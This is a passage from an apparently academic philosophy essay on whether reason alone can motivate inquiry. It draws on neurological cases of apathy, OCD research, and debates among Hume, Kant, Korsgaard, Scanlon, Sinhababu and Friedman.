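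Some of these patients were clearly thinking at least some of the time. One of Laplane's patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and another patient lay in bed counting ceiling tiles. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) reported eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities, and some had compulsions, a few very elaborate. Counting to a multiple of nine starts without a prompt and has a definite end, but it doesn't seem to serve anything the patient wants. The counting looks like a control rule, except that he felt driven to follow it.

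Their minds can also produce images during sleep. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013), in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, studied 13 patients and 13 healthy people over two nights. Six of the patients had completely blank minds while awake, and one had a partly blank mind. When woken from REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly, 92% of the healthy group reported some mental content, compared with only four patients (31%). Two of the four had blank minds during the day. The patients' dreams were short and contained nothing bizarre or emotional.

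Leu-Semenescu and colleagues suggest that signals from the brainstem produce simple dream images without help from the systems these patients have lost. This fits Hume's view that ideas can come to people without their wanting them. But a dreamer isn't trying to settle a question, so the study doesn't show that an inquiry could start in the same way. The patients who reported no dreams may have dreamed and forgotten it.

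### Money, effort and dopamine

The patients might lack emotion, or they might have emotions that no longer affect what they do. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested this by asking patients to squeeze a hand grip. In one task the instructions specified how hard to squeeze, and in the other the patients could win money by squeezing harder. They followed the instructions about as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease but, unlike that group, didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake. Their skin conductance, a common measure of emotional arousal, still responded to the money.

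If the measure is reliable, these patients reacted emotionally to a reward but did not act to get it, so they lacked a motivational state more than an emotion. The neurotransmitter dopamine seems to be important for that state. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* (2024) describes mice with depleted dopamine that still seem to enjoy pleasant things but are less willing to work for the best ones.

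Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, gave dopamine drugs to KD, a 41-year-old man who had become apathetic after strokes on both sides of his basal ganglia. His IQ was normal and he wasn't depressed. He had lost his job and hadn't applied for unemployment benefit. He used to love music, but after moving to a new flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered".

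In one test, KD had to move his eyes to a target when a light turned green. He won more money the sooner he moved, but moving too early cost him a small fine. Since people take about a fifth of a second to react, he had to guess when the light would change to win a lot. Healthy people made such early movements on 42% of trials, but KD made them on only 8%. An hour after one dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, his rate rose from 14% to 43% during a session. It fell again when he stopped taking the drug. Another drug, ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, raised it to 45%. By then KD was also talking more spontaneously and taking an interest in his surroundings, and he had found a job.

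This is impressive, but KD was only one man, and the study didn't compare the drugs with a placebo in his case. The test also measured eye movements, not thoughts. *Auto-activation deficit in schizophrenia* (Leroy, Petyt and colleagues, 2017) describes a second man, whose apathy score fell from 27 to 11 out of 36 after he started taking a drug that imitates dopamine. But his doctors had also withdrawn an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine, and most of the improvement came after that, so it isn't clear which change helped him.

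Trials of such drugs against apathy in Parkinson's disease have had mixed results. One reason may be that apathy has several causes. *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2025) distinguishes four kinds, and separates a loss of intellectual interests from a failure to start thinking. *The social dimension of apathy* (2026), a study of 11,243 people, treats apathy as distinct from depression but describes continuing disagreement about its components. A drug that helped KD may do little for someone whose apathy has a different cause.

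### What people will pay to find out

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang, Hsu, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) asked healthy people in a brain scanner to read trivia questions and rate how curious they were about the answers. Activity in the caudate nucleus, which the professor's strokes had damaged, rose with their curiosity. In a further experiment, people could see an answer only by spending one of a limited number of tokens or by waiting, and they were more willing to do either when they were more curious. They were most curious when they had some idea of the answer but weren't sure.

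Lau, Ozono, Kuratomi and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of magic tricks. The more curious people were about how a trick worked, the more willing they were to risk an electric shock to find out. When hungry, they took similar risks for food. *Schizotypy and subclinical depression relate to specific trait curiosity dimensions* (2026) cites other experiments with trivia and magic tricks in which curiosity also improved memory.

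So curiosity works much like a desire, in that people will give something up to satisfy it. This supports Hume's decision to list it among the passions. But these experiments offered people answers that somebody else already had. Hume thought that curious people mostly enjoy working things out for themselves, which the experiments didn't test.

*Engaged curiosity* (2025) examined something closer to real thinking. It recorded 19 physicians thinking aloud about simulated patients, and found 44 moments when something about the patient worried or interested them and they kept thinking about it. One remark about a patient's difficulties made a doctor's "hackles go up". However, the researchers were looking for emotionally engaged interest, so they wouldn't have counted a doctor who calmly kept thinking. The study shows that worry often comes before further thought, but it doesn't show that worry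 is necessary for it.

### Washing that does not satisfy

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have the opposite problem from the professor. They may wash their hands or check a lock again and again, even though they think this is excessive. When the psychologist Graham Reed asked patients about it, most described being unable to stop rather than being driven to start. One said he couldn't move on because he couldn't convince himself that he had finished.

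Szechtman and Woody (2004), in *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation*, built a theory on this idea. They propose that people have a motivational system for dealing with possible dangers, such as germs or intruders. Food in the stomach ends hunger, but nothing in the world can show people that no danger is left. Someone who sees that the door is locked can still wonder about the window. According to the theory, checking or washing normally produces a "feeling of knowing" that the job is done, which turns the motivation off, but in people with the disorder this feeling is missing or too weak.

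The theory differs from Hume's account of doubt, in which a settled belief makes people stop asking. Compulsive washers can see that their hands look clean, but this doesn't reassure them. If Szechtman and Woody are right, people need a certain feeling as well as the evidence before they can comfortably stop.

*When Too Much Is Not Enough* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2012) tested the theory by comparing 57 patients who washed compulsively with 57 people who had no known mental disorder. Each participant moved a hand around in a bin for two minutes. Depending on the group, the bin held clean foam beads, dry diapers or wet diapers, and the diapers were in hospital wastebins labelled "Pediatrics". Participants then washed for up to thirty seconds, and later for as long as they liked. The researchers tracked how much each person's heart rate varied with breathing, because this variation shrinks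 when people are alert to danger.

If the disorder were a problem of starting, the diapers should have alarmed the patients more than the other participants, but the researchers detected no such difference. The groups differed after the thirty-second wash, which calmed the patients much less. After both groups had washed for as long as they wanted, the difference in heart rate shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but the patients had washed for much longer and still felt less satisfied.

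This last result supports the theory but limits it. The patients eventually left the sink without the feeling that is supposed to make people stop. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the body has two stop signals. Longer washing can produce the quick one, but the patients lack the slower one, which would keep them from becoming alarmed again. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

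In a second experiment, 13 patients who compulsively *checked* things put their hands into the wet diapers, and washing calmed them as well as it calmed 15 healthy people. Their problem with stopping therefore seemed to be limited to checking, although with such small groups the researchers could easily have missed a difference. *In the wake of a possible mistake* reports a later test of checking. People sorted pills, supposedly to try out a new medication system, and the experimenters then suggested that they might have made dangerous mistakes. Patients who checked compulsively were no more alarmed at first than other people, but ninety seconds of checking calmed only the other people. This experiment comes closest to inquiry, because the participants were trying to find out whether they had made a mistake.

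An earlier study tried to change the feeling of knowing itself, which none of these studies did. In *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*, Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005) hypnotised 149 people, of whom 91 were easy to hypnotise and 58 were not. They asked some participants to imagine touching something disgusting, such as vomit, and told some that washing their hands would give them little or no satisfaction. Easily hypnotised people who received both suggestions washed for about twenty seconds longer. Neither suggestion alone had a clear effect on them, and blocking satisfaction made little difference to people who were hard to hypnotise.

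The people who were hard to hypnotise served as a check on whether participants were just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The check isn't perfect, because one of them was among three people who washed for about five minutes. All three had received both suggestions, and Woody and colleagues left them out of the main analysis as outliers.

Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005), in *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, objected that the theory relied on a selective reading of the evidence and left many symptoms unexplained. They also thought some of its predictions were false and others untestable. In their reply, *Motivation, Time Course, and Heterogeneity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Woody and Szechtman admitted that they had overstated how many patients have compulsions without obsessions, and that the theory doesn't seem to explain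 some symptoms, such as having a tune stuck in one's head.

Woody and Szechtman also discussed a man who spent an evening going back to check some equipment, first on foot, then by bus and finally by taxi. He might have failed to stop once or started three times. In their view, he had a problem with stopping if he was uneasy the whole time, and a problem with starting if his worry disappeared and came back. The same question arises about any inquiry that someone drops and takes up again, so starting and stopping may be harder to separate in practice than in theory.

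These experiments measured washing, checking, heart rate and satisfaction, but someone who can't stop washing her hands might have no trouble putting down a crossword. Woody and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment is more informative about compulsive behaviour than about obsessive thoughts.

### Half an hour over two dates

Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area behind and above the eyes. Many score normally on intelligence tests but show little emotion and make disastrous choices. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes Elliot, who lost this area to a tumour and the operation to remove it. At work, Elliot might spend an entire afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, by size or by something else.

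Damasio offered another patient a choice of two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The man took out his diary and spent nearly half an hour going through reasons for and against each date, including his other appointments and the likely weather. Damasio finally told him to come on the second date. The man said that was fine, and left.

Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain such cases. According to this hypothesis, when people consider an option that resembles one that went badly before, their bodies react, or their brains simulate a bodily reaction, and they get an unpleasant gut feeling. Gut feelings lead people to rule out some options and favor others before they have worked out the costs and benefits. Damasio argues that without such feelings, a decision could take forever.

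The main experimental evidence comes from a gambling task in which participants turn over cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card wins $100, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card wins only $50, but every ten cards bring just $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. In 1994 Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others found that healthy people gradually moved to the safer decks, while patients kept returning to the bad ones. In a later experiment, healthy people began to sweat slightly before choosing a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients didn't, and some kept choosing bad decks even after working out which they were.

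Later researchers questioned most of this. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that people who chose well usually knew enough to explain why, so gut feelings needn't have guided them. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noted that the bad decks start with several wins, so players learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came earlier, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients' problem may therefore be trouble unlearning a preference rather than a lack of gut feelings. People whose nervous systems no longer produce normal bodily reactions can also do well at the task. Damasio can reply that their brains may simulate the reactions, but this makes his hypothesis harder to test.

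Even if the task showed what Damasio thought it did, it would tell us little about how people choose what to consider, because the player only has to pick from four decks already on the table. The case of the man with the diary is more informative, although it is only an anecdote. De Sousa's hypothesis that emotions control salience suggests that someone with blunted emotions would be swamped by irrelevant facts. But the things this man considered, such as his other appointments and the weather, were relevant to choosing a date. He had trouble seeing that the choice wasn't worth half an hour. The professor's case supports the same interpretation, since he showed little emotion but answered questions appropriately. Emotion may do more to help people decide when they have thought enough than to help them find what is relevant, though neither man was completely without emotion.

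### What a brain injury can show about thinking

The patients with auto-activation deficit are good evidence that people need more than the ability to reason to start thinking. It is less certain that what they lack is a motivational state. Laplane thought that the basal ganglia help to activate the frontal cortex in general, and his team found reduced activity there in patients. On that view, what the patients lack is closer to a general activating signal than to a desire. Habib thinks they can no longer turn the value they place on things into action or thought, and he points out that one of his patients, a retired policeman, had normal blood flow in the frontal lobes. The experiments with money also favour Habib, because a general lack of activation wouldn't explain why patients squeezed hard when told to but not when offered more money.

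But the patients also show that something other than a motive can start a person thinking. The professor started thinking when someone asked him a question. Nothing else in his behaviour suggests that he wanted to be polite, though a follower of Hume could say that he must have. The question may simply have set off the thoughts that answered it, as the sound of a bus makes people think of a bus. If so, even human beings can think on request without wanting to, and the patients mainly show that thinking needs something to start it.

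A brain injury can show only how that kind of brain works. People die when their hearts stop, but that doesn't mean every animal needs a heart, and jellyfish live without one. In Habib's model, which he calls speculative, a circuit for motivation drives the circuits for movement and spontaneous thought, so damaging it stops both. Evolution may have arranged human brains this way because thinking uses energy and animals that thought aimlessly went hungry. The professor's case doesn't rule out another kind of reasoner that has no such circuit and starts thinking at a set time each day.

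The professor's explanation of why he still got out of bed complicates Hume's claim. He said he forced himself to get up and did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm". Hume would call this a calm passion, while a rationalist might say that reason was moving him. Whichever it was, it was enough to get him to lectures and board meetings, but in seven years it did not lead him to ask his neurologist a question.

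## Whether reason can supply its own motive to inquire

The professor with the damaged caudate nucleus got up in the morning because he thought he ought to, though he had no wish to. Rationalists believe that reason can move people in this way without help from a passion. If so, it might also move them to inquire. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought that reason raises questions of its own accord, because it has an interest and even needs. But he used "reason" in a wider sense than Hume did, so whether his view counts against Hume's depends on what he included in it.

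### Kant on the interest of reason

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant attributed an interest to every faculty of the mind. He defined an interest as a principle that contains "the condition on which alone" the faculty "is called into exercise". An interest in this sense is whatever must be in place before someone uses the faculty, so the definition applies to what starts people thinking. Kant thought that reason determines the interests of the other faculties as well as its own.

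Kant distinguished between using reason theoretically, to find out what is the case, and using it practically, to decide what to do. Reason's theoretical interest is in knowledge that goes all the way back to first principles, and its practical interest is in directing the will towards a final and complete end.

Kant says that only the further development of reason counts as its interest, while freedom from contradiction is a condition of having reason at all. A hermit with six consistent beliefs, though perfectly logical, would therefore have done almost nothing to satisfy the interest of reason. Kant looks for the impulse to inquire somewhere other than in contradiction, though contradiction might have seemed the one thing in logic that could start a reasoner thinking.

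Kant finds such a motive in the search for explanations. Suppose a child asks why the path is wet, and her father says that it rained. She asks why it rained, and when he tells her about clouds, she asks where clouds come from. Each answer depends on something further. Kant thought that reason looks for something that depends on nothing further, which he called the unconditioned. In a passage quoted in *Kant on the Necessity of Metaphysics* (2008), he wrote that pure reason puts such questions to itself and is "impelled by its own need" to answer them as well as it can.

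This would explain why people start inquiring, since any fact that depends on something else gives them a further question to ask. It also gives inquiry a direction, from facts to what explains them. But almost every fact depends on something, so it doesn't explain why the child asks about the path and not about the boiling point of mercury. It also doesn't explain why anyone stops, because Kant held that nobody can find the unconditioned in any possible experience. Hume stopped thinking about doubts he couldn't settle by having dinner and playing backgammon, while Kant stopped by arguing that some questions are beyond human knowledge.

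### A need that nobody feels

In his 1786 essay *What Does it Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?*, Kant compares thinking to finding one's way outdoors. A traveller who can see the sun at noon knows where south is, but to find west he must also be able to tell his right hand from his left. Kant says that he does this by a feeling, because the two hands show no outward difference. Similarly, when neither logic nor experience can settle a question, a thinker can orient himself by what reason needs.

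Not every unanswered question involves such a need. Kant says that there may be spirits nobody can perceive, but people can explain what they observe without them, so inquiring into them is mere curiosity. He thought that the question of God's existence did involve a need, because people could not understand the order they find in nature without assuming that God exists. The theory of natural selection later explained much of that order in living things, which suggests that a real need for an explanation can lead people to the wrong one.

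Kant also concedes that the theoretical need to assume that God exists is only conditional, because it arises if people want to judge the first causes of things. The practical need is unconditional, because people have to make moral judgments whether they want to or not. So in this essay, at least, the theoretical need seems to depend on already wanting to judge, and the woman in the chair, who wants nothing, would not have it.

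*The Conative Character of Reason in Kant's Philosophy* (Kleingeld, 1998) examines four ways of understanding Kant's language about reason having needs ("conative" means to do with striving). Taken literally, this language contradicts Kant's own view that all feeling belongs to the senses. Kant noticed the problem and wrote in a footnote to his essay on orientation that "Reason does not feel; it sees its lack". He added that reason produces the feeling of a need through a drive for knowledge.

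The footnote suggests a more modest reading, on which reason *causes* human beings to feel a need. Kleingeld objects that this leaves the crucial step unexplained. A being could conceivably have the idea of a complete system of knowledge, realise that its own knowledge falls short, and not care. The drive for knowledge is supposed to connect seeing that one's knowledge is incomplete with wanting to complete it, but Kant doesn't explain what this drive is or whether it belongs to reason. If it belongs to human nature instead, he can't claim that every finite rational being has it, as he does about the practical need.

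Kleingeld shows that Kant's arguments rely on the needs he attributes to reason, so his talk of needs isn't just decoration, unlike his talk of the "birth certificate" of a concept. Kant claims a "right of need", by which a person may assume something that nobody can prove or disprove, provided that it involves no contradiction and satisfies a need of reason. Kleingeld also considers whether "need" might just mean logical necessity, as when we say that someone who accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" needs to conclude *q*. Kant can't mean this, because the right of need applies only where logic doesn't settle the matter.

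Kleingeld prefers to read the needs of reason as an analogy of a kind that Kant describes. Kant says that a hand mill can symbolise a despotic state because the parts of each are related to the whole in a similar way, though the two look nothing alike. Likewise, reason is related to certain ideas, such as that of a complete system of knowledge, as a living thing is related to what it needs. This reading makes Kant consistent, but it doesn't explain what gets a thinker to start inquiring. On Kleingeld's account no theory could, since Kant denied that people can have theoretical knowledge of how reason produces the feeling of a need.

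Her example of a being that notices the gap and doesn't care is the same case as the woman in the chair, described differently. If such a being is possible, the ability to notice a gap in one's knowledge doesn't include any tendency to try to fill it. A Kantian can accept that such a being is possible and still say that something is wrong with it.

### Korsgaard's reply to the sceptic

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, developed a reply of this kind for action. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, separates two doubts about whether reason can guide what people do. One is about what reason requires. Hume doubted that it could tell anyone which ends to pursue. The other is about whether reason can motivate anyone, whatever it requires. Korsgaard argues that the doubt about motivation has no force of its own:

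1. A consideration gives people a reason to act only if it is capable of motivating them in so far as they are rational.
2. People aren't always rational, because rage, grief and illness, among other things, can interfere.
3. So when a consideration fails to move someone, it may still be a reason, and the person may be irrational.
4. So nobody can show that reason is unable to motivate people just by pointing to people it doesn't move. One first has to show that it requires nothing of them.

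The argument also applies to inquiry. Suppose a man gets a letter suggesting that his pension has lost half its value, puts the letter in a drawer, and never looks into it. Hume would say that he doesn't care enough about the pension, or that his dread of bad news is stronger. Korsgaard could say that he has a reason to look into it and that dread prevents him from responding to it. His behaviour fits both descriptions, so the example doesn't show that reason can't start an inquiry.

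Korsgaard also points out that Hume's own account of action needs something besides desires and beliefs. One can imagine a being that works out how to get what it wants but isn't motivated by that conclusion. A farmer who wants to save his hay and believes that loading the cart will save it must also have the capacity to be motivated by that belief. The man who nearly drowned in his pool may have briefly lost this capacity. Hume would have to say that the man no longer wanted to come up, or that he wanted something else more.

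Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, thinks this reply avoids the sceptic's question. Korsgaard argues that since nobody asks for a special psychological mechanism to explain how a sound argument convinces a rational person, nobody should ask for one to explain how a good reason moves her to act. Russell answers that the comparison with belief is weakest on the very point the sceptic doubts, because a reason for action has to set someone's body in motion and a belief doesn't. Saying that rational people respond to reasons describes what it is to be rational, but doesn't explain how they do it. He compares this to a flame that fails to light a piece of wood. We might find that the wood was damp, but we can also ask how flames set anything alight.

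Inquiry includes both things Russell contrasts. A person who already has the evidence in mind may only need to draw the conclusion, and Korsgaard's comparison fits this case well because Carroll's Tortoise lacked a disposition to infer. Getting the evidence is more like other actions. Someone has to open the drawer and telephone the pension company, and Russell's demand for an explanation is fair in this case.

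But the same demand applies to Hume. Saying that desires are states that move people doesn't explain much about why a desire for the hay moves the farmer. A fuller answer would describe what happens in the farmer's brain, perhaps in the circuits that failed in the professor. Kantians could appeal to the same circuits to explain how a judgment that one ought to do something leads to action. So Russell is right that Korsgaard hasn't shown how reason moves anyone, but it doesn't follow that only desire can do so.

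### The mathematician and the stamps

T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu disagree about how reasons and desires are connected with attention, and an example makes their views easier to compare. Suppose a mathematician wonders how many ways there are to fold a strip of stamps into a pile one stamp wide. Three stamps in a row can be folded in six ways and four in sixteen, and she wants a formula for any number. As far as she knows, nobody has any use for one. She has a paper due, considers the stamps a waste of time, and resolves on Monday to forget them. On Tuesday she misses her stop because she is folding her bus ticket to work on the problem.

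In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon says that a person has a desire "in the directed-attention sense" if her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of something. On this view, the mathematician's desire consists in how things strike her. It keeps seeming to her that the case of seven stamps would be worth trying, because it might reveal the pattern. Scanlon allows that this can happen even when a person has decided she has no good reason to go on. His example is someone who has concluded that a new computer would be no use to him but still finds himself eagerly reading the advertisements. He still seems to see a reason to buy one, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

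If Scanlon is right, desire doesn't have to motivate people from outside their reason, because desiring something already means seeing apparent reasons for it. He supports this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about the radios being on. Scanlon thinks that this urge isn't what people ordinarily mean by a desire, and that it gives the man no reason to turn on the radios.

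Sinhababu reverses the order of explanation in *Humean Nature* (2017). He holds that the mathematician notices the case of seven stamps because she already wants to know the answer. On his theory, a desire moves people to act, makes them attend to whatever they associate with its object, and gives them pleasure or displeasure as their prospects of attaining it improve or worsen. Vivid images of the object strengthen all these effects.

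This explains some things about the mathematician that Scanlon's account does not. A folded road map catches her eye, although it isn't a reason to do anything. She is delighted when a pattern holds for five stamps, and cross when a student interrupts her. She feels more drawn to the problem when she sees a strip of stamps on a colleague's desk. Scanlon could explain each of these separately, but Sinhababu explains them all with one state. This also shows that he isn't just using "desire" as a name for whatever makes her think about stamps, because it would count against his theory if she kept returning to the problem without caring at all whether she made progress.

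The brain-damaged patients in the hand-grip experiment raise a difficulty for Sinhababu, because the prospect of money aroused them without making them squeeze harder. If a single state produces both the feeling and the effort, we would expect them to occur together. Sinhababu could reply that the damage blocked one of the state's effects but left the state itself intact. That is possible, but the patients' responses would fit equally well with a theory on which separate states produce feeling and effort.

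Sinhababu's account also leaves a role for reason. Wanting a formula may keep the mathematician's attention on the stamps, but she knows from her training that the case of seven might help and that the colour of the stamps won't. A person who wanted the formula just as badly but knew no mathematics would look at the same strip and see nothing worth trying. So the desire seems to explain why she stays with the problem, and her understanding explains much of what she considers.

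On either account she is a poor example of reason in control, since her considered judgment is that she should stop and she doesn't. The rationalist has a better case if she promises a colleague to check a long proof in a field that bores her, and spends three days reading every line carefully, without curiosity. Scanlon would say that her judgment that she has a reason to check the proof is enough to explain why she does. Sinhababu would say that she wants to keep her promise. His theory predicts that she would feel at least slightly uneasy about skipping a page and slightly relieved to reach the end. If she felt neither, he could say that the desire was very weak, but a weak desire is a poor explanation of three days of careful reading.

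### Counting the windows of the Chrysler Building

If Korsgaard is right, the sceptic and the rationalist have to settle what reason requires before they can settle whether it motivates. For inquiry, this means asking whether reason ever requires people to take up a question, whatever they want. Evidence might seem to create such a requirement, since reason works with evidence.

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, shows that the usual rules about evidence have little to do with inquiry. She imagines that she is in the window business and has to find out how many windows the Chrysler Building in New York has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. During that hour she could learn many other things by watching the crowd or working out what time it is in Shanghai. If she sees someone walking a dog, she could conclude that he isn't walking a peacock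 or a polar bear. To get the count right, she has to ignore nearly all of this.

According to a rule that most philosophers of knowledge accept, people may believe anything for which they have excellent evidence. According to a rule of inquiry that Friedman proposes, anyone who wants to find the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to finding it. She argues that these conflict:

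1. She wants to know the number of windows by the end of the day, and she can find out only if she concentrates on counting now.
2. So, by the rule of inquiry, she ought to concentrate on counting now.
3. She can't do that and also work out the time in Shanghai.
4. If someone ought to do one thing, she isn't permitted to do another that rules it out.
5. So she isn't permitted to work out the time in Shanghai.
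6. But she has excellent evidence about the time in Shanghai, so by the rule of belief she is permitted to form a belief about it.

Some philosophers go further and say that people *ought* to believe whatever their evidence supports. She then ought both to count and to form all the other beliefs her evidence supports, and she can't do both. Even if the stronger rule only describes an ideal, it is an odd ideal for an inquirer. She would come closer to it by spending the hour learning everything she could about the people outside the station than by counting, but she wouldn't get the number she came for.

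Friedman's point differs from Harman's advice not to clutter the mind with trivialities. She says the information she ignores may be important to her, and that she has to ignore it only because she can't do everything at once.

Friedman considers several ways to resolve the conflict. One could accept that the rules are inconsistent, or say that rules of inquiry and rules of belief belong to separate subjects. One could also give up the rule of inquiry, but she doesn't see how, because inquirers have aims and need to take the means to them. She prefers to give up the general permission to believe what one's evidence supports. This has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose a diner should be working out her share of the bill but instead listens to the next table and learns that a man there had twenty-eight guests at Thanksgiving. She now knows this, but on Friedman's view, coming to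 know it was an epistemic mistake, not just rude or a waste of time.

Most of the replies try to keep the ordinary permission. In *Inquiry and the Epistemic*, David Thorstad argues that the two kinds of rule answer different questions. On this view, the diner should not have been listening but should believe what she heard, and these judgments don't contradict each other. Flamini, in *On Instrumental Zetetic Normativity*, argues that duties to inquire are always practical, so the conflict is an ordinary one between a practical duty and a rule of belief. Cao, in *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, divides the rules of belief into those that guide people in producing knowledge, which need the revision Friedman wants, and evaluative ones, which don't guide inquiry. Haziza, in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, also thinks philosophers can resolve the conflict without giving up the familiar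 rules.

Thorstad's answer seems the simplest, and it fits how people talk. A teacher can tell a pupil that he was right about the football score but should have been listening to the lesson. Friedman would reply that a theory of knowledge is arbitrary if it covers the moment when someone forms a belief but not the work that led up to it. But a theory can cover both and judge them by different rules.

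Either way, the dispute supports Hume more than the rationalist. Of the rules in Friedman's example, only the rule of inquiry requires anyone to count windows, and it applies only to people who *want* the answer. She mentions a version on which a person should either take the steps needed to find an answer or stop wanting it, so someone could comply by losing interest. She says that all her inquirers can have excellent reasons to want what they want, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the evidence about windows.

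### Reasons to believe and reasons to ask

Philosophers known as instrumentalists think that even the rules of belief depend on what people want. On their view, people should follow their evidence because truth is one of their goals and following evidence is a good way to reach it. Thomas Kelly attacked this view in 2003. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, quotes his definition of it as the view that epistemic rationality is "instrumental rationality in the service of one's cognitive or epistemic goals", where "epistemic" means to do with knowledge.

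Kelly objects that people have reasons to believe many things that serve none of their goals. Suppose you have never cared whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and you come across strong evidence that he was. You then have a reason to believe it, although no goal of yours depends on it. In another of his examples, you plan to see a film and don't want to know beforehand how it ends. If someone tells you the ending anyway, you have a strong reason to believe him, although believing him frustrates what you wanted. If reasons for belief came from people's goals, you would have no reason to believe either claim.

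An instrumentalist could say that everyone has a general goal of believing the truth. Kelly denies this, and the film is a good counterexample, because you would rather have no belief about its ending than a true one. Others attribute the goal to a group instead of the individual. Members of a community rely on one another for information, so the community benefits if they believe what the evidence supports, and perhaps you should believe the evidence about Russell's hand for the community's sake. *Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) asks whether such shared goals can explain why rules of belief seem to apply to people unconditionally. There is reason to doubt that they can, since a castaway who will never speak to anyone again would still be making a mistake if he saw smoke on the horizon and concluded that nothing was burning.

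Kelly's argument is convincing, but it concerns what to believe once you have evidence and doesn't give you a reason to look for it. You sensibly avoided finding out how the film ended before someone told you, and you did nothing wrong by never asking which hand Russell wrote with. Kelly could accept this, and Friedman lists him among the philosophers who think that rules for action are never epistemic.

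Evidence can come close to requiring people to inquire. If a bookkeeper's total is ninety pounds higher than the bank's, she should stop being sure of her total. Kelly's argument implies that this is so even if she doesn't care about the money. The question of what the total is would then be open again. But it can be open without her working on it, as Friedman's question about the letters "S.S." was for a week. To conclude that she should add up the total again, the bookkeeper needs something else, such as a customer who will lose ninety pounds if she doesn't.

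Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry under Bounds*, offers a theory of what that further thing is for bounded agents, whose time, memory and attention are limited. According to a summary of the book, *Inquiry under Bounds (Part 3)*, an act is right if it promotes more value than the alternatives, and inquiry is an activity like any other, though often a mental one. So the bookkeeper should add up the column again if this would do more good than anything else she could do with the time. *Inquiry under Bounds (Part 4)* argues that a theory for such agents must account for trade-offs and stakes. Other things being equal, people should think more slowly about more important matters.

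This theory can require someone to open a question that doesn't interest her. Suppose a sick child has to get to a hospital on the coast, and the woman in the chair is the only person who knows both that the trains aren't running and that the last bus leaves at six. On Thorstad's view, the right thing for her to do is surely to put the two facts together and warn the child's parents. She doesn't want to, but the value of the child's life doesn't depend on what she wants. A follower of Hume can reply that it depends on what somebody wants, even if that person isn't her, and the argument then becomes the general dispute about whether value depends on desire.

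If the rationalist is right in that dispute, there would be reasons to inquire that hold whatever the inquirer wants, and the woman in the chair would have one. These reasons would come from the importance of the answer, not from logic or her evidence about trains. She could use reason in Hume's narrow sense to work out what follows about the bus, but to see why she should think about it, she would need to recognise that the child's life matters. She could recognise this and still sit there, so the question of what moves people would remain.

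### Is an interest of reason just a passion?

A follower of Hume can accept nearly everything Kant says about the interest of reason. If that interest leads people to prefer a complete explanation to a partial one and to look for the missing part, it is a motivational state. Kant himself connects interest with motivation. He defines an interest as a feeling of delight in the thought that something exists, and says that willing something is the same as taking an interest in it, as Kleingeld notes. Kant seems only to have added a love of explanation to Hume's list of calm passions, and Hume had already written a section on the love of truth.

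The rationalist can answer that needs of reason have an authority that inclinations lack. Thomas Wizenmann raised a version of the charge during Kant's lifetime. He objected that if a need could justify an assumption, a man in love with a beauty he had invented could conclude that she existed. Kant replied that only a need of reason can justify an assumption, and that the man's love is an inclination. Inclinations differ from person to person, and nobody makes a mistake by lacking one. But Kant held that every finite rational being has the need of practical reason, so someone who didn't respond to it would fail to meet a standard that applies to him.

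On this view, the rationalist can accept that thinking needs a motivational state but deny that the state is a passion in Hume's sense. Reason requires an interest of reason, whereas Hume holds that a passion can be neither required by reason nor contrary to it. The engineer who doesn't care whether the bridge is safe would then be making a mistake that reason could in principle correct.

This is a good answer, but it supports the rationalist more on the normative question than on the causal one. If a thinker can lack this interest, then one that does won't begin to inquire, however well it can infer. Kleingeld's indifferent being seems possible, and a theorem prover draws inferences by fixed rules without any interest in what they explain. The rationalist can reply that neither has reason in the full sense. That may be so, but the reply makes the interest part of the definition of reason,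 and Hume never denied that reason together with an interest could move people.

Kant says that "all interest is ultimately practical" and that the interest of theoretical reason is only conditional. He also restricts needs to finite beings. Scaglia (2024), in *Reason and Its Bedürfnis* ("need"), argues that reason's needs make it local, meaning that it aspires to the whole but works properly only within a limited framework. A mind that already knew everything would have nothing to look for. So the interest of reason, as Kant describes it, belongs to thinkers who lack something and have practical aims.

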